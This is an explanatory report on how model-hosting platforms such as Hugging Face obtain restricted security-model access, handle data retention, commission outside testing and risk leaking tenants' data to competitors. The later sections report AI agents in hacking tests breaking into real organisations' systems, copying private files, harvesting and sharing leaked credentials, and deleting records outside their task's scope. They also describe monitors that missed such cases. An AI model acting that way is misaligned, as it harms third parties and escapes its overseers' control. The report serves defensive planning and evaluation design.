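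Individual members can lose access if they remove their security key. OpenAI also found a fault in its verification process and cut off the individual Blue users affected. It invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A defender who relied on one of those accounts during an incident would have been in the same position as Hugging Face in July.

### Joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing

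Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give the makers of important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* include Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Hugging Face. More than 40 other organisations also received it. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

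A platform that wants this kind of access today applies to a broader scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The scheme has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
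| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An administrator applies for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number and describing its security work. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their own accounts. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace their access keys, which connect their software to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication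 and stop accepting long-lived keys.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A platform's in-house team must name its leader and show that the company has an established security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also show that its testers are qualified and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The approval requirement is especially relevant to a platform that rents its servers, since its own managers may not have authority over all the machines.

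After approval, an administrator assigns access to particular staff or projects. The model should then help with the work the tier permits, although Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some legitimate requests. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, the mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. A platform needs separate approval to do security work for its customers.

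Trusted access is useful in an emergency mainly to companies that have already joined. The agents were on Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July, so even with Defense Access's two-day target, a company that applied when it noticed the intrusion might have received its answer after the attack was over.

Anthropic can reject applicants for reasons unrelated to their competence. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it considered whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and whether the organisation mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It works with the US government to review every new applicant for Specialized Access. For current models, existing Glasswing members move into that tier without new approval, so some large cloud companies have a level of access that a rival platform might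 struggle to get. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What the lab receives and how long it keeps it

The lab first learns about a platform from its application, which can include the size of the security team, its plans and a redacted report of an earlier test. Once the platform's staff start using the models, the lab also receives account and usage data. OpenAI classes user profiles, usage statistics, billing information and support requests as system data, separate from the content that customers submit.

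An analyst's prompts may contain source code, internal server names, credentials from a log or parts of a tenant's private file. The model's answers can be at least as sensitive. If the model finds flaws in the platform's code, the lab receives a list of weaknesses that the platform has not yet fixed.

OpenAI's API lets a customer's software use its models. By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts and answers sent through the API for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Files that a customer stores on OpenAI's servers generally stay there until the customer deletes them. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

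By default, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of conversations with its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot normally read the retained conversations. If an automatic system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days. This is a problem for a platform investigating an intrusion, because an automatic system is likely to flag a log full of real attack commands.

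Both labs argue that they need to look at several conversations together to recognise some kinds of misuse. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or detection tools in another. A longer record makes this pattern visible but does not by itself show who is asking, because an incident responder might well ask the same questions in the same order.

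The labs differ more over who should keep the record of prompts and answers. Some customers can get zero data retention, which means the lab does not keep their prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which keeps the content on infrastructure the customer controls while automatic systems check it for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but cannot see the content unless the customer shares it.

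Anthropic initially insisted on holding the data itself, and admitted in a risk report quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that the policy would be unpopular. It has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. This suits a platform that does not want outsiders reading its logs, but it is a weaker safeguard if the person misusing the model also reviews the warnings.

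| | OpenAI API | Anthropic's Mythos models, business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal retention | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety | 30 days, with exceptions for law and flagged content |
| Review by lab staff | Generally none under zero retention; OpenAI may impose review of flagged content on particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks | Approved reviewers may read flagged content |
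| Training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's explicit permission |
| Zero retention for security work | Requires approval separate from Daybreak; GPT-6 Cyber generally also requires Private Safety Processing | Only for customers with an exemption until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available |

Zero retention has gaps that an analyst could easily miss. It does not cover OpenAI's file storage, so a log uploaded there can remain even if the platform has zero retention for its prompts. OpenAI also asks members not to send secrets or other companies' confidential data to its support staff unless it specifically instructs them to. An analyst complaining about a refusal might break this rule by pasting the whole blocked request into a support ticket.

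Companies other than the lab may also hold the data. If a platform uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained prompts stay with that cloud provider, which may be a rival host. To use Anthropic's verification programme through Google's Agent Platform, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. A small hub that wants to keep its flaws secret from larger competitors should therefore check which companies receive its prompts, as well as the lab's terms.

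### How hosted and self-hosted models compare

Hosted models are improving quickly at security work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier. Neither comparison includes GLM-5.2, so they don't show a platform how much skill it would give up by keeping its data in house. To find out, it would have to try a hosted model and an in-house one on an old log or on code with known flaws.

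A self-hosted model has a clear advantage in confidentiality because the platform does not need to trust a lab's retention policy or worry that a reviewer might see a tenant's file. However, the platform must secure the machines that run the model and, during an intrusion, make sure that the attacker has not reached them too. Protected hardware could eventually let a lab process data that its own staff cannot read.

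Hosted models are cheap for occasional use. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log took up 1,000 tokens, reading the whole log once would cost about $136. A real investigation would involve many readings and a lot of output, but it would probably still cost little compared with the incident itself.

A self-hosted model has no per-request fee but needs powerful hardware, which may sit idle between incidents. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller company could afford to do the same. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently meaning Nvidia's small desktop computers, but gave no measurements. Hosting platforms already have suitable hardware, so their extra cost is probably lower than most companies'.

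Misuse is easier to control with hosted models than with open-weight ones. A lab hosting a model can check its customers, watch for suspicious patterns and cut off an account. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and someone with a copy can remove its safeguards. But a lab's controls on hosted models apply only to people outside the lab. The July intrusion came from an internal test, so stricter customer vetting would not have prevented it.

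### Restricted models or open ones?

Anthropic's main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Project Glasswing gave selected organisations time to find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available or reached criminals. The argument depends on those organisations using the time well, and on rival developers not releasing an equally capable open model first.

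Anthropic also argues that a user who can give a model any instruction is much more dangerous than one who receives only a finished result. Its Claude Security product therefore uses Mythos to scan a customer's code but returns only a description of each flaw and a suggested repair. This lets more companies use the model's findings without being able to ask it for an attack. It reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't make the customer's code any more confidential, since the code still has to reach the model.

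The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Hugging Face, wants defenders to have open models they can run themselves. Hugging Face's experience is the strongest evidence for this position, because its analysts could start work without waiting for a lab's approval, and no provider could see the log or block their requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" in OpenAI's July statement.

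A government can also interrupt access to a hosted model. Anthropic had to temporarily withdraw Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored access for some American organisations after the government approved. A company that had built its defences around the model would have had to find a replacement. An open-weight model keeps working for anyone who already has a copy, even if its developer or a government changes the rules.

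The Alliance's members have commercial interests in this argument, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Hugging Face distributes the models. Nvidia was also a Glasswing launch partner, so at least one leading member sees no contradiction in using both open and restricted models. Hugging Face did not ask labs to remove the safeguards from their hosted models. It probably makes sense for a platform to keep live credentials and tenants' files on its own machines, and to use a hosted model for code it can safely let a lab see.

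### How many flaws have the models found?

By June 2026, the roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic described as high or critical in severity. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 serious flaws in the core of one popular operating system. The model also found a flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google has fixed it. These results leave little doubt that the models can find flaws in large, well-tested programs, but users are not protected until the flaws are fixed.

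The totals do not show how many of the flaws remain dangerous. Maintainers may since have fixed some flaws or decided that some reports were wrong or trivial. When OpenAI published its figures, it was still working with partners and open-source developers to report and fix the operating system flaws.

A platform can fix its own code as soon as its engineers have time, but it has to wait for the vendor to fix third-party software, such as the Artifactory server that OpenAI's agents exploited. Reporting vulnerabilities faster may only add to the vendor's backlog.

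## How can a platform let outsiders test its systems without exposing its customers?

A platform can let outsiders look for leaks between its customers without showing them any real customer's files. It sets up fake customer accounts, fills them with invented records and asks the testers to try to get from one account into another. The platform also has to block the testers' machines from reaching anything outside the test, because written rules are not enough, especially when the tester is an AI agent that may misread or ignore them.

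### Four levels of access

Outsiders' access can range from an email address for reporting flaws to a permanent view of the platform's internal systems.

| Level | What the tester sees | What the platform must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public vulnerability reporting | What any user of the service can see | That people who find a flaw will report it privately |
| Bug bounty | Usually the same, plus any test accounts the platform provides | That researchers it may never have met will keep to the rules |
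| Commissioned penetration test | The agreed systems, often with accounts and technical documents | The named testers, their employer and the barriers around the test |
| Standing access | Source code, settings or internal systems, for as long as the arrangement lasts | The outside company's staff, its own security and any future owner |

Many companies list a contact address for security reports from the public in a file called security.txt, at a standard place on their website. Hugging Face's file gives an email address but does not list the systems researchers may test or the methods they may use. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Pas besoin de nous pirater »*, reported in September that the file also had a note for AI agents. The note points them to the public version of the CyberGym hacking test and says there is "no need to hack us". An agent looking for private solutions, as OpenAI's agents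 were in July, would have little reason to follow this advice.

A bug bounty gives more people a reason to look for flaws. As of January 2025, Hugging Face ran a private bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes, and researchers had to email for an invitation. A private scheme lets the platform know who is testing it, but a researcher who stumbles on a flaw may not want to wait for an invitation. GitHub, which hosts software code, now runs a public and a private scheme. It made the change after receiving a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

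Labs invite outside testers too. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a public safety bounty to its existing security bounty to collect reports of serious misuse risks that don't count as security flaws. Researchers who test AI systems worry about their legal position, and SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a standard set of promises that companies can adopt to reassure them.

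In a commissioned test, the platform chooses the testers and can show them more. Some commissioned work poses almost no risk to customers. For example, the security firm Trail of Bits audited Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face developed to store models more safely, and needed the format's code but no customer's model. A test of the running service is riskier because customers' files may be on the same machines.

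Hugging Face has also given ongoing access to Wiz, a cloud security company. It announced that it was using Wiz to continuously check its cloud systems for weaknesses and unsafe settings, and praised the resulting central report on storage, computing and networks. Such a report would also help an attacker, so Hugging Face's security came to depend partly on Wiz's. Wiz's researchers also tested the platform directly and found weaknesses in its sandboxes, which Hugging Face has since fixed.

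A lab competes with some of the platform's customers, so its testing should rarely go beyond a penetration test on artificial data. With standing access, the lab would keep seeing new material long after it had found the flaws it was looking for.

### What the large cloud providers allow

Hugging Face rents servers from several cloud providers. Like any hub that does this, it can authorise tests of its own software but has to follow each provider's rules for testing the underlying systems.

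| | AWS (Amazon) | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Not needed for listed services | Not needed | Not needed |
| What customers may test | Their own infrastructure on those services | Resources they own or have explicit permission to test | Their own projects |
| Important limits | No tests of unlisted services | No access to other customers' data, no use of other people's credentials, no denial-of-service tests | No effect on other customers' applications |
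| If a tester finds a flaw in the cloud itself | Report it to AWS | Stop and report it to Microsoft | Report it through Google's reward programme |

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* invites customers to test their own infrastructure, but only on listed services. The list omits some services, including Connect Customer, for which AWS says it does not support any penetration tests by customers. A March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* listed eight permitted services and barred customers from testing AWS's own infrastructure.

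According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers don't need to notify Google of a test that affects only their own projects. However, Google forbids customers to test its services for vulnerabilities unless their agreement expressly permits it, and applies the same policy to AI agents. A hub that wants to test how its software interacts with Google's should therefore check its agreement first.

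Azure customers have not needed Microsoft's approval for a penetration test since 2017. An outside tester needs the customer's explicit written authorisation, which Microsoft will not give on the customer's behalf. Microsoft advises keeping the document at hand because its automatic systems sometimes mistake a test for an attack, and it may interrupt even a valid test. It also forbids testers to use other people's credentials, including publicly leaked ones like those OpenAI's agents used in July.

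Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* has the most useful rules for a shared platform. Microsoft encourages researchers to create a few trial tenants and use them to show that one tenant can read another's data. Researchers may also try to break out of some of the containers that separate customers' programs. If they succeed, they must report it immediately and go no further. They may prove that a flaw gives them an administrator's powers, but may not use those powers to explore.

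These rules let a researcher demonstrate a serious flaw on the live service without opening a real customer's file. But they depend on the researcher stopping in time, because someone who has just broken out of a container may already be able to read another customer's data.

### An authorised test, step by step

A hub that commissions its own test can add more protection by giving the testers a copy of the system to attack. A careful test might go as follows:

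1. The platform writes down the scope, including the systems that are off limits. It also gets permission from any cloud provider whose own systems the testers would have to attack.
2. It creates test accounts with the same powers as an ordinary customer's, so that the testers never need to borrow a real one.
3. It builds a copy of the system and fills it with artificial data. The copy runs the same software as the live service but has its own passwords and keys and no connection to the live databases. If the two shared a password, a flaw in the copy could lead straight to real customers.
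4. The testing company names the people who will take part. Each of them gets a separate login, so that the platform can tell who saw what.
5. The platform records what the testers do and keeps the logs where they cannot change them.
6. Both sides agree when the test must stop, for example if real customer data appears or a tester reaches a system outside the scope. Each side names someone who can stop it at any hour.
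7. A tester who comes across real data by accident stops reading, makes no copy and tells the platform where it was. The platform secures the data, works out who has seen it and decides whether it must tell the tenant.
8. The testers report each flaw privately, with enough detail for the platform to reproduce it. Microsoft, for example, forbids researchers to tell anyone else about a valid flaw until it has confirmed the repair.
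9. The platform repairs the flaw and checks whether its engineers made the same mistake elsewhere.
10. The testers try again, using variations on the original method as well, because a hurried repair may block only the exact method in the report.
11. The testers delete their copies of data, code and notes, and the platform cancels their accounts. The platform keeps the report and the logs in case a question comes up later.

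Testers working on a copy can miss flaws caused by an old password or forgotten setting that exists only on the live service. A sensible compromise is to do the risky work on the copy, then repeat a few harmless checks on the live service with fake tenants, much as Microsoft allows.

### What Hugging Face's scanning partners receive

Hugging Face also relies on outside companies to scan what its users upload. Some model formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so an uploaded model can carry malicious software. Scanning protects people who download models, but it does not test whether the platform isolates its customers from one another.

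| Scanner | What the partner receives | Latest sign that the scanning continues |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, picklescan and TruffleHog | Hugging Face runs these tools itself, on public and private files | Hugging Face's documentation covered all three types of scan in July 2026 |
| Protect AI | Public files | Hugging Face listed it in July 2026 |
| JFrog | Public model files and their settings files | Hugging Face listed it in July 2026 |
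| Cisco | Public files | Hugging Face still scanned for malware in July 2026, but its page did not name Cisco |
| VirusTotal | Not specified in its announcement | The announcement itself, in October 2025 |

Hugging Face scans the most sensitive material itself with tools that outside companies helped to build, so those companies do not need to receive private files. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes checking every file in a repository each time a user changes something. The company uses ClamAV to look for malicious software and picklescan to look for dangerous code in pickle files, a common but risky model format. Hugging Face says it also runs TruffleHog on both public and private repositories to look for passwords and access tokens that users have uploaded by mistake, and emails the owner if it finds one that works. To confirm that a secret works, though, TruffleHog has to try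 it with the service that issued it.

Protect AI has worked with Hugging Face since October 2024. Its Guardian scanner checks files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues. Protect AI now belongs to the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its website still mentioned the partnership in June 2026. The purchase did little harm to tenants' confidentiality because Protect AI received only public files. If it had been scanning private models, Palo Alto Networks would have gained access that the tenants had never considered.

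Palo Alto Networks also sells model scanning directly to companies. Its *Scan a Hugging Face Model* tells customers to download private Hugging Face models and scan them locally.

JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, became a Hugging Face scanning partner in March 2025. *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes JFrog scanning models in public repositories, though the company's announcement said it would scan "all ML models" on Hugging Face, which could include private ones (JFrog, 2025). Hugging Face shows the results to other users on its site, so mistakes can hurt a model's publisher. JFrog found that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked unsafe were false alarms. It was promoting its own scanner at the time, but it supported the claim with a harmless test file that existing scanners had flagged.

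Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, announced that it would scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face. It also uses what it learns about the models there in its own security products, so a scanning partner can gain commercially without seeing anything private.

VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many malware scanners, announced that Hugging Face users would see its findings beside each file, with a link to a public report. It did not specify whether Hugging Face would send it files or only their hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files' contents. If VirusTotal already has a file with the same hash, it can return the earlier result without receiving the file again. Sending only the hash of a private model would reveal very little about it, while sending the file would give VirusTotal the model itself.

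Anyone can already download most public files, so sharing them with a scanner adds little risk. Publishers that let everyone see a model's page but approve each download should ask whether the scanners treat the model as public.

### What changes when the tester is an AI agent

AI agents can work through the night and try far more approaches than a human team. They also make mistakes that a professional tester would be unlikely to make, as Anthropic found when it checked its own records after OpenAI's announcement in July.

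Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and a closer study of the first three. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack.

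Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took several hundred rows of data from a live database and deleted some records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

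The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Two of the first three victims had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. A platform that lets an agent test its systems therefore cannot assume that outside organizations will notice and report an agent that breaks into theirs.

In July, Anthropic thought that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments suggested this was optimistic for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues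 that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic also built simulated tests, including one in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. In its replication of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on a real platform. Even so, 30% is far too high for a platform to rely on an agent's judgement when the agent can access real customers' files.

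The platform should enforce the test's scope in the network. The agent's machine should be able to connect only to the test copy and to the model that runs the agent. If the agent mistakes a stranger's server for its target, the connection fails. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Network barriers can fail too, as OpenAI's did in July. Anthropic now asks its outside testing partners to check the barriers before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the partners should first have the model try to escape from its sandbox while people watch closely, preferably with a second sandbox around the first. They should also make sure the task can be solved, because an agent whose target is missing or offline tends to look for another one. So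 in a platform test, someone should pause the agent whenever the copy of the system crashes.

Some tests need internet access, which makes them harder to contain. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with its partners whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's scope.

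Instructions are still worth writing well. Anthropic recommends telling an agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the agent may treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

The platform also needs an automated monitor that can stop the agent, since a person may react too slowly. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Monitors that checked the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, they also classified the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore check the agent's connections against the list of permitted systems, regardless of the agent's stated reason for making them.

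Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and monitors. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR will be able to interview staff and read records from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI limited the dates its examiners could study in July.

An AI tester also leaves more copies of the data than a human tester does, in its trace and on the servers of any lab that hosts the model. The final deletion has to include those copies, but the lab may not be able to delete its own until its retention period ends.

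### An example with two fake tenants

Suppose a lab offers to test a hub's dataset processor, the kind of service that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. The hub wants to know whether one tenant could use the processor to read another tenant's private data.

The hub builds a copy of the processor and creates two fake tenants, A and B. It gives each tenant a private dataset of 1,000 invented customer records. Every record contains a different random marker, long enough that it could not turn up anywhere else by chance. The lab's AI agent gets tenant A's login and has five days to find anything that belongs to tenant B. The agent can connect only to the copy, which cannot connect to the internet or the live service.

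Before the agent starts, the hub tests its alarms by copying one of B's markers into A's account, confirming that the monitoring program finds it, and then removing it. The hub also logs every attempt to read B's files, because a search for markers alone would miss data that the agent had encrypted, as OpenAI's agents did with one private archive in July.

The processor passes if the agent completes the agreed attempts and neither the marker search nor the logs show that it reached B's data. The logs must also show that its attempts reached the processor, because an agent stuck at a broken login for five days would also find nothing. A pass means this agent could not get through this version of the software in the time it had. A better model or a later software update could change the result.

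The processor fails the test if A can read even one of B's records, or if the agent obtains the processor's own password for B's storage, even without using it. The monitoring program stops the run, and the lab reports how the agent got in and which marker it found. Because B's records are invented, no customer loses anything. The hub repairs the flaw, replaces all the markers and asks the lab to try again.

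The test stops early if the agent reaches a system outside the copy or opens an unmarked record, which could belong to a real customer. The test then can't reliably show whether A can read B's data. The hub disconnects the agent, saves the logs and finds out whose record it was. It has to treat the event as a possible security incident, and the lab has to find every copy of the record in its own systems, including the agent's trace. Nobody should restart the test until the hub knows how real data got into the copy or how the agent got out.

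## How could confidential data reach a competitor?

A tenant's confidential data could reach a competitor if another tenant broke into its files or if someone used stolen credentials to enter the platform's internal systems. Someone with legitimate access, such as an administrator, a tester or a shared contractor, could also pass on what they saw. A competitor could learn a good deal from logs, even without access to the files.

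A leak becomes more serious as it moves from exposure to copying, use and harm. Exposure means an outsider could have read the data, and copying means an outsider took it. Use means a competitor acted on it, for example by changing a product. Harm means the owner lost something as a result, such as customers or a technical lead. Each stage leaves less public evidence than the one before, because a server can log a download but not what someone later does with the data.

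| Route | What a competitor could learn | How it could use this | Furthest stage shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant reaches another's files | Unreleased models, datasets and prompts | Run the model, or prepare a rival product | Copying, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
| Source code and credentials open further systems | How the platform works, and whatever the credentials unlock | Enter more systems | Copying and further intrusion, in July 2026 |
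| Administrators, testers and business partners see inside | Models, training methods and sales | Build a competing product sooner | Access under contract, with one cloud company planning to train on a partner's outputs |
| Logs reveal interests and plans | Which models and datasets customers use, and how much | Decide what to build and when to launch it | Use, by at least one cloud company |
| A contractor serves rivals | Several labs' unreleased models and plans | Time a release, or avoid a rival's failed experiments | Exposure, at METR in 2026 |

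There is no public proof that a company lost customers or a technical lead in any of these cases. Private benchmarks are a partial exception, because exposing the answers can make the test unreliable even if no competitor tries to use them.

### From one tenant to another

Some model files can contain code, so in 2024 researchers at the security company Wiz tested whether a customer could upload a malicious model and use it to get outside their own isolated part of the hosting platform.

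Wiz's researchers examined Hugging Face's services for running customers' models and Spaces, which hosts applications. They took over the shared service for running models and obtained credentials that could have given them access to other customers' private models. In Spaces, they could download and overwrite other customers' packaged applications. Wiz describes this as access an attacker could have gained, so the finding shows that customers' data was exposed, not that anyone stole it. Hugging Face fixed the problems and had the repairs checked in its annual penetration test.

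The Information reported that the researchers could have edited private models as well as read them. It said that 50,000 organisations used Hugging Face, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. A competitor able to edit a model could make a rival's product give worse answers without stealing anything, and the rival might blame its own engineers.

Wiz found a similar weakness at Replicate, another platform for running models, and reported it in January 2024. A malicious model could have reached a shared queue that carried every customer's prompts and results. The researchers planned their demonstration around a second account of their own to avoid interfering with real customers, and showed that they could read a request and change the answer. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the flaw compromised no customer data. Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* reports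 that the company encrypted its internal traffic and removed some of the models' network privileges within 24 hours.

TechTarget reports that Wiz later published research on similar problems at SAP AI Core, a business AI service, and that Hugging Face had to reset keys and tokens in June 2024 after detecting suspicious activity in Spaces. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference, described a single flaw that affected cloud providers across the industry. In one of its two case studies, Replicate, the flaw opened a new path to the same queue of customers' prompts. Replicate had closed the earlier path, but this flaw was in a different layer of software.

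The Wiz researchers stopped once they had proved their point, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into a different Hugging Face service, the dataset processor, and copied private files. OpenAI reports that one agent downloaded a 731 MB benchmark file through the company's internal Artifactory server. A tenant's private file therefore passed through an AI lab's systems, although nobody at the lab had asked for it.

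### How credentials open further systems

Stolen credentials can put a tenant's files at risk even if the barriers between accounts work. In December 2023, Lasso Security found exposed tokens for more than 600 Hugging Face accounts, some belonging to Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* cites this as an example of users accidentally exposing their own information.

The problem persisted in 2026. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them where other agents could get them. Over the next three days, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging service. They used the network credentials to get past a barrier that protected the company's code.

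A competitor could find unreleased features in a platform's code. Internal messages may be even more revealing, since engineers use them to discuss launch dates and customers' problems. But the code is probably most useful to an attacker, who can search it for weaknesses that give access to tenants' files.

Labs face the same danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Anyone with a copy of a stolen key can use it until the owner replaces the key, even if the original thief's copy is deleted.

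### What administrators and business partners can see

An administrator can see confidential data without breaking in, because repairing failed jobs, restoring lost files and investigating abuse may require opening customers' data. Outside testers and investigators can end up with similar powers. For example, while stopping the July intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a sandbox that belonged to the Modal customer, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier. The logs helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack.

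Large cloud companies have openly received labs' secrets under contract, whereas misuse of tenants' files by a Hugging Face administrator is only a possibility. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered five companies to provide documents about three partnerships. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three investors also develop their own AI models.

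The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is unusually detailed because the staff could read internal documents. But it leaves out many names to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding is about.

| Information | What FTC staff found |
|---|---|
| Models and methods | Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, in certain cases with the right to test or sell it |
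| Engineers' know-how | At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company's teams |
| Model outputs | At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs |
| Sales | At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends |
| Future needs | Cloud companies learned what chips and data centres the labs would want |

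One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. Another document discussed the risk that a cloud company would clone its partner's research. FTC staff were concerned that cloud companies could use the information to develop products that compete with their own partners, and would have an advantage over companies outside the partnerships. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, warned in the agency's press release that partnerships could "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition".

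This sharing differs from a leak because the labs agreed to it and got money, computing power and technical help in return. How freely they agreed is debatable. The staff note that labs had few other sources of so much money and computing power, which weakens a lab's bargaining position if it wants to withhold something.

The study is much less informative about safeguards. A cloud company could, for example, prevent the staff who support a lab from talking to the staff who build competing models. In its summary, the FTC leaves open how cloud companies share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams, so outsiders can't judge whether a secret given to one team stays there.

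The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law or attempt a full analysis of the effect on competition. Their evidence ends in September 2024, and the companies may have changed the terms since. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported only part of the report.

In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained enough control over OpenAI. However, a company can learn a partner's secrets without controlling it.

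### What logs reveal

Suppose a company that has never worked in medicine starts searching a hub for X-ray datasets, then uploads large private files every night for a month. A competitor who saw only the hub's log of this activity could guess what the company was building and roughly when it would be ready. OpenAI's agents read search records in July while looking for benchmark answers, but another intruder might have read them to learn what users were searching for.

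When a customer uses a lab's model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the cloud company can routinely see how popular the model is and which industries are adopting AI. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company compared the use of its own models with that of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results. This is the clearest documented case of a platform using information about its competitors, although the public version of their report omits what the company decided.

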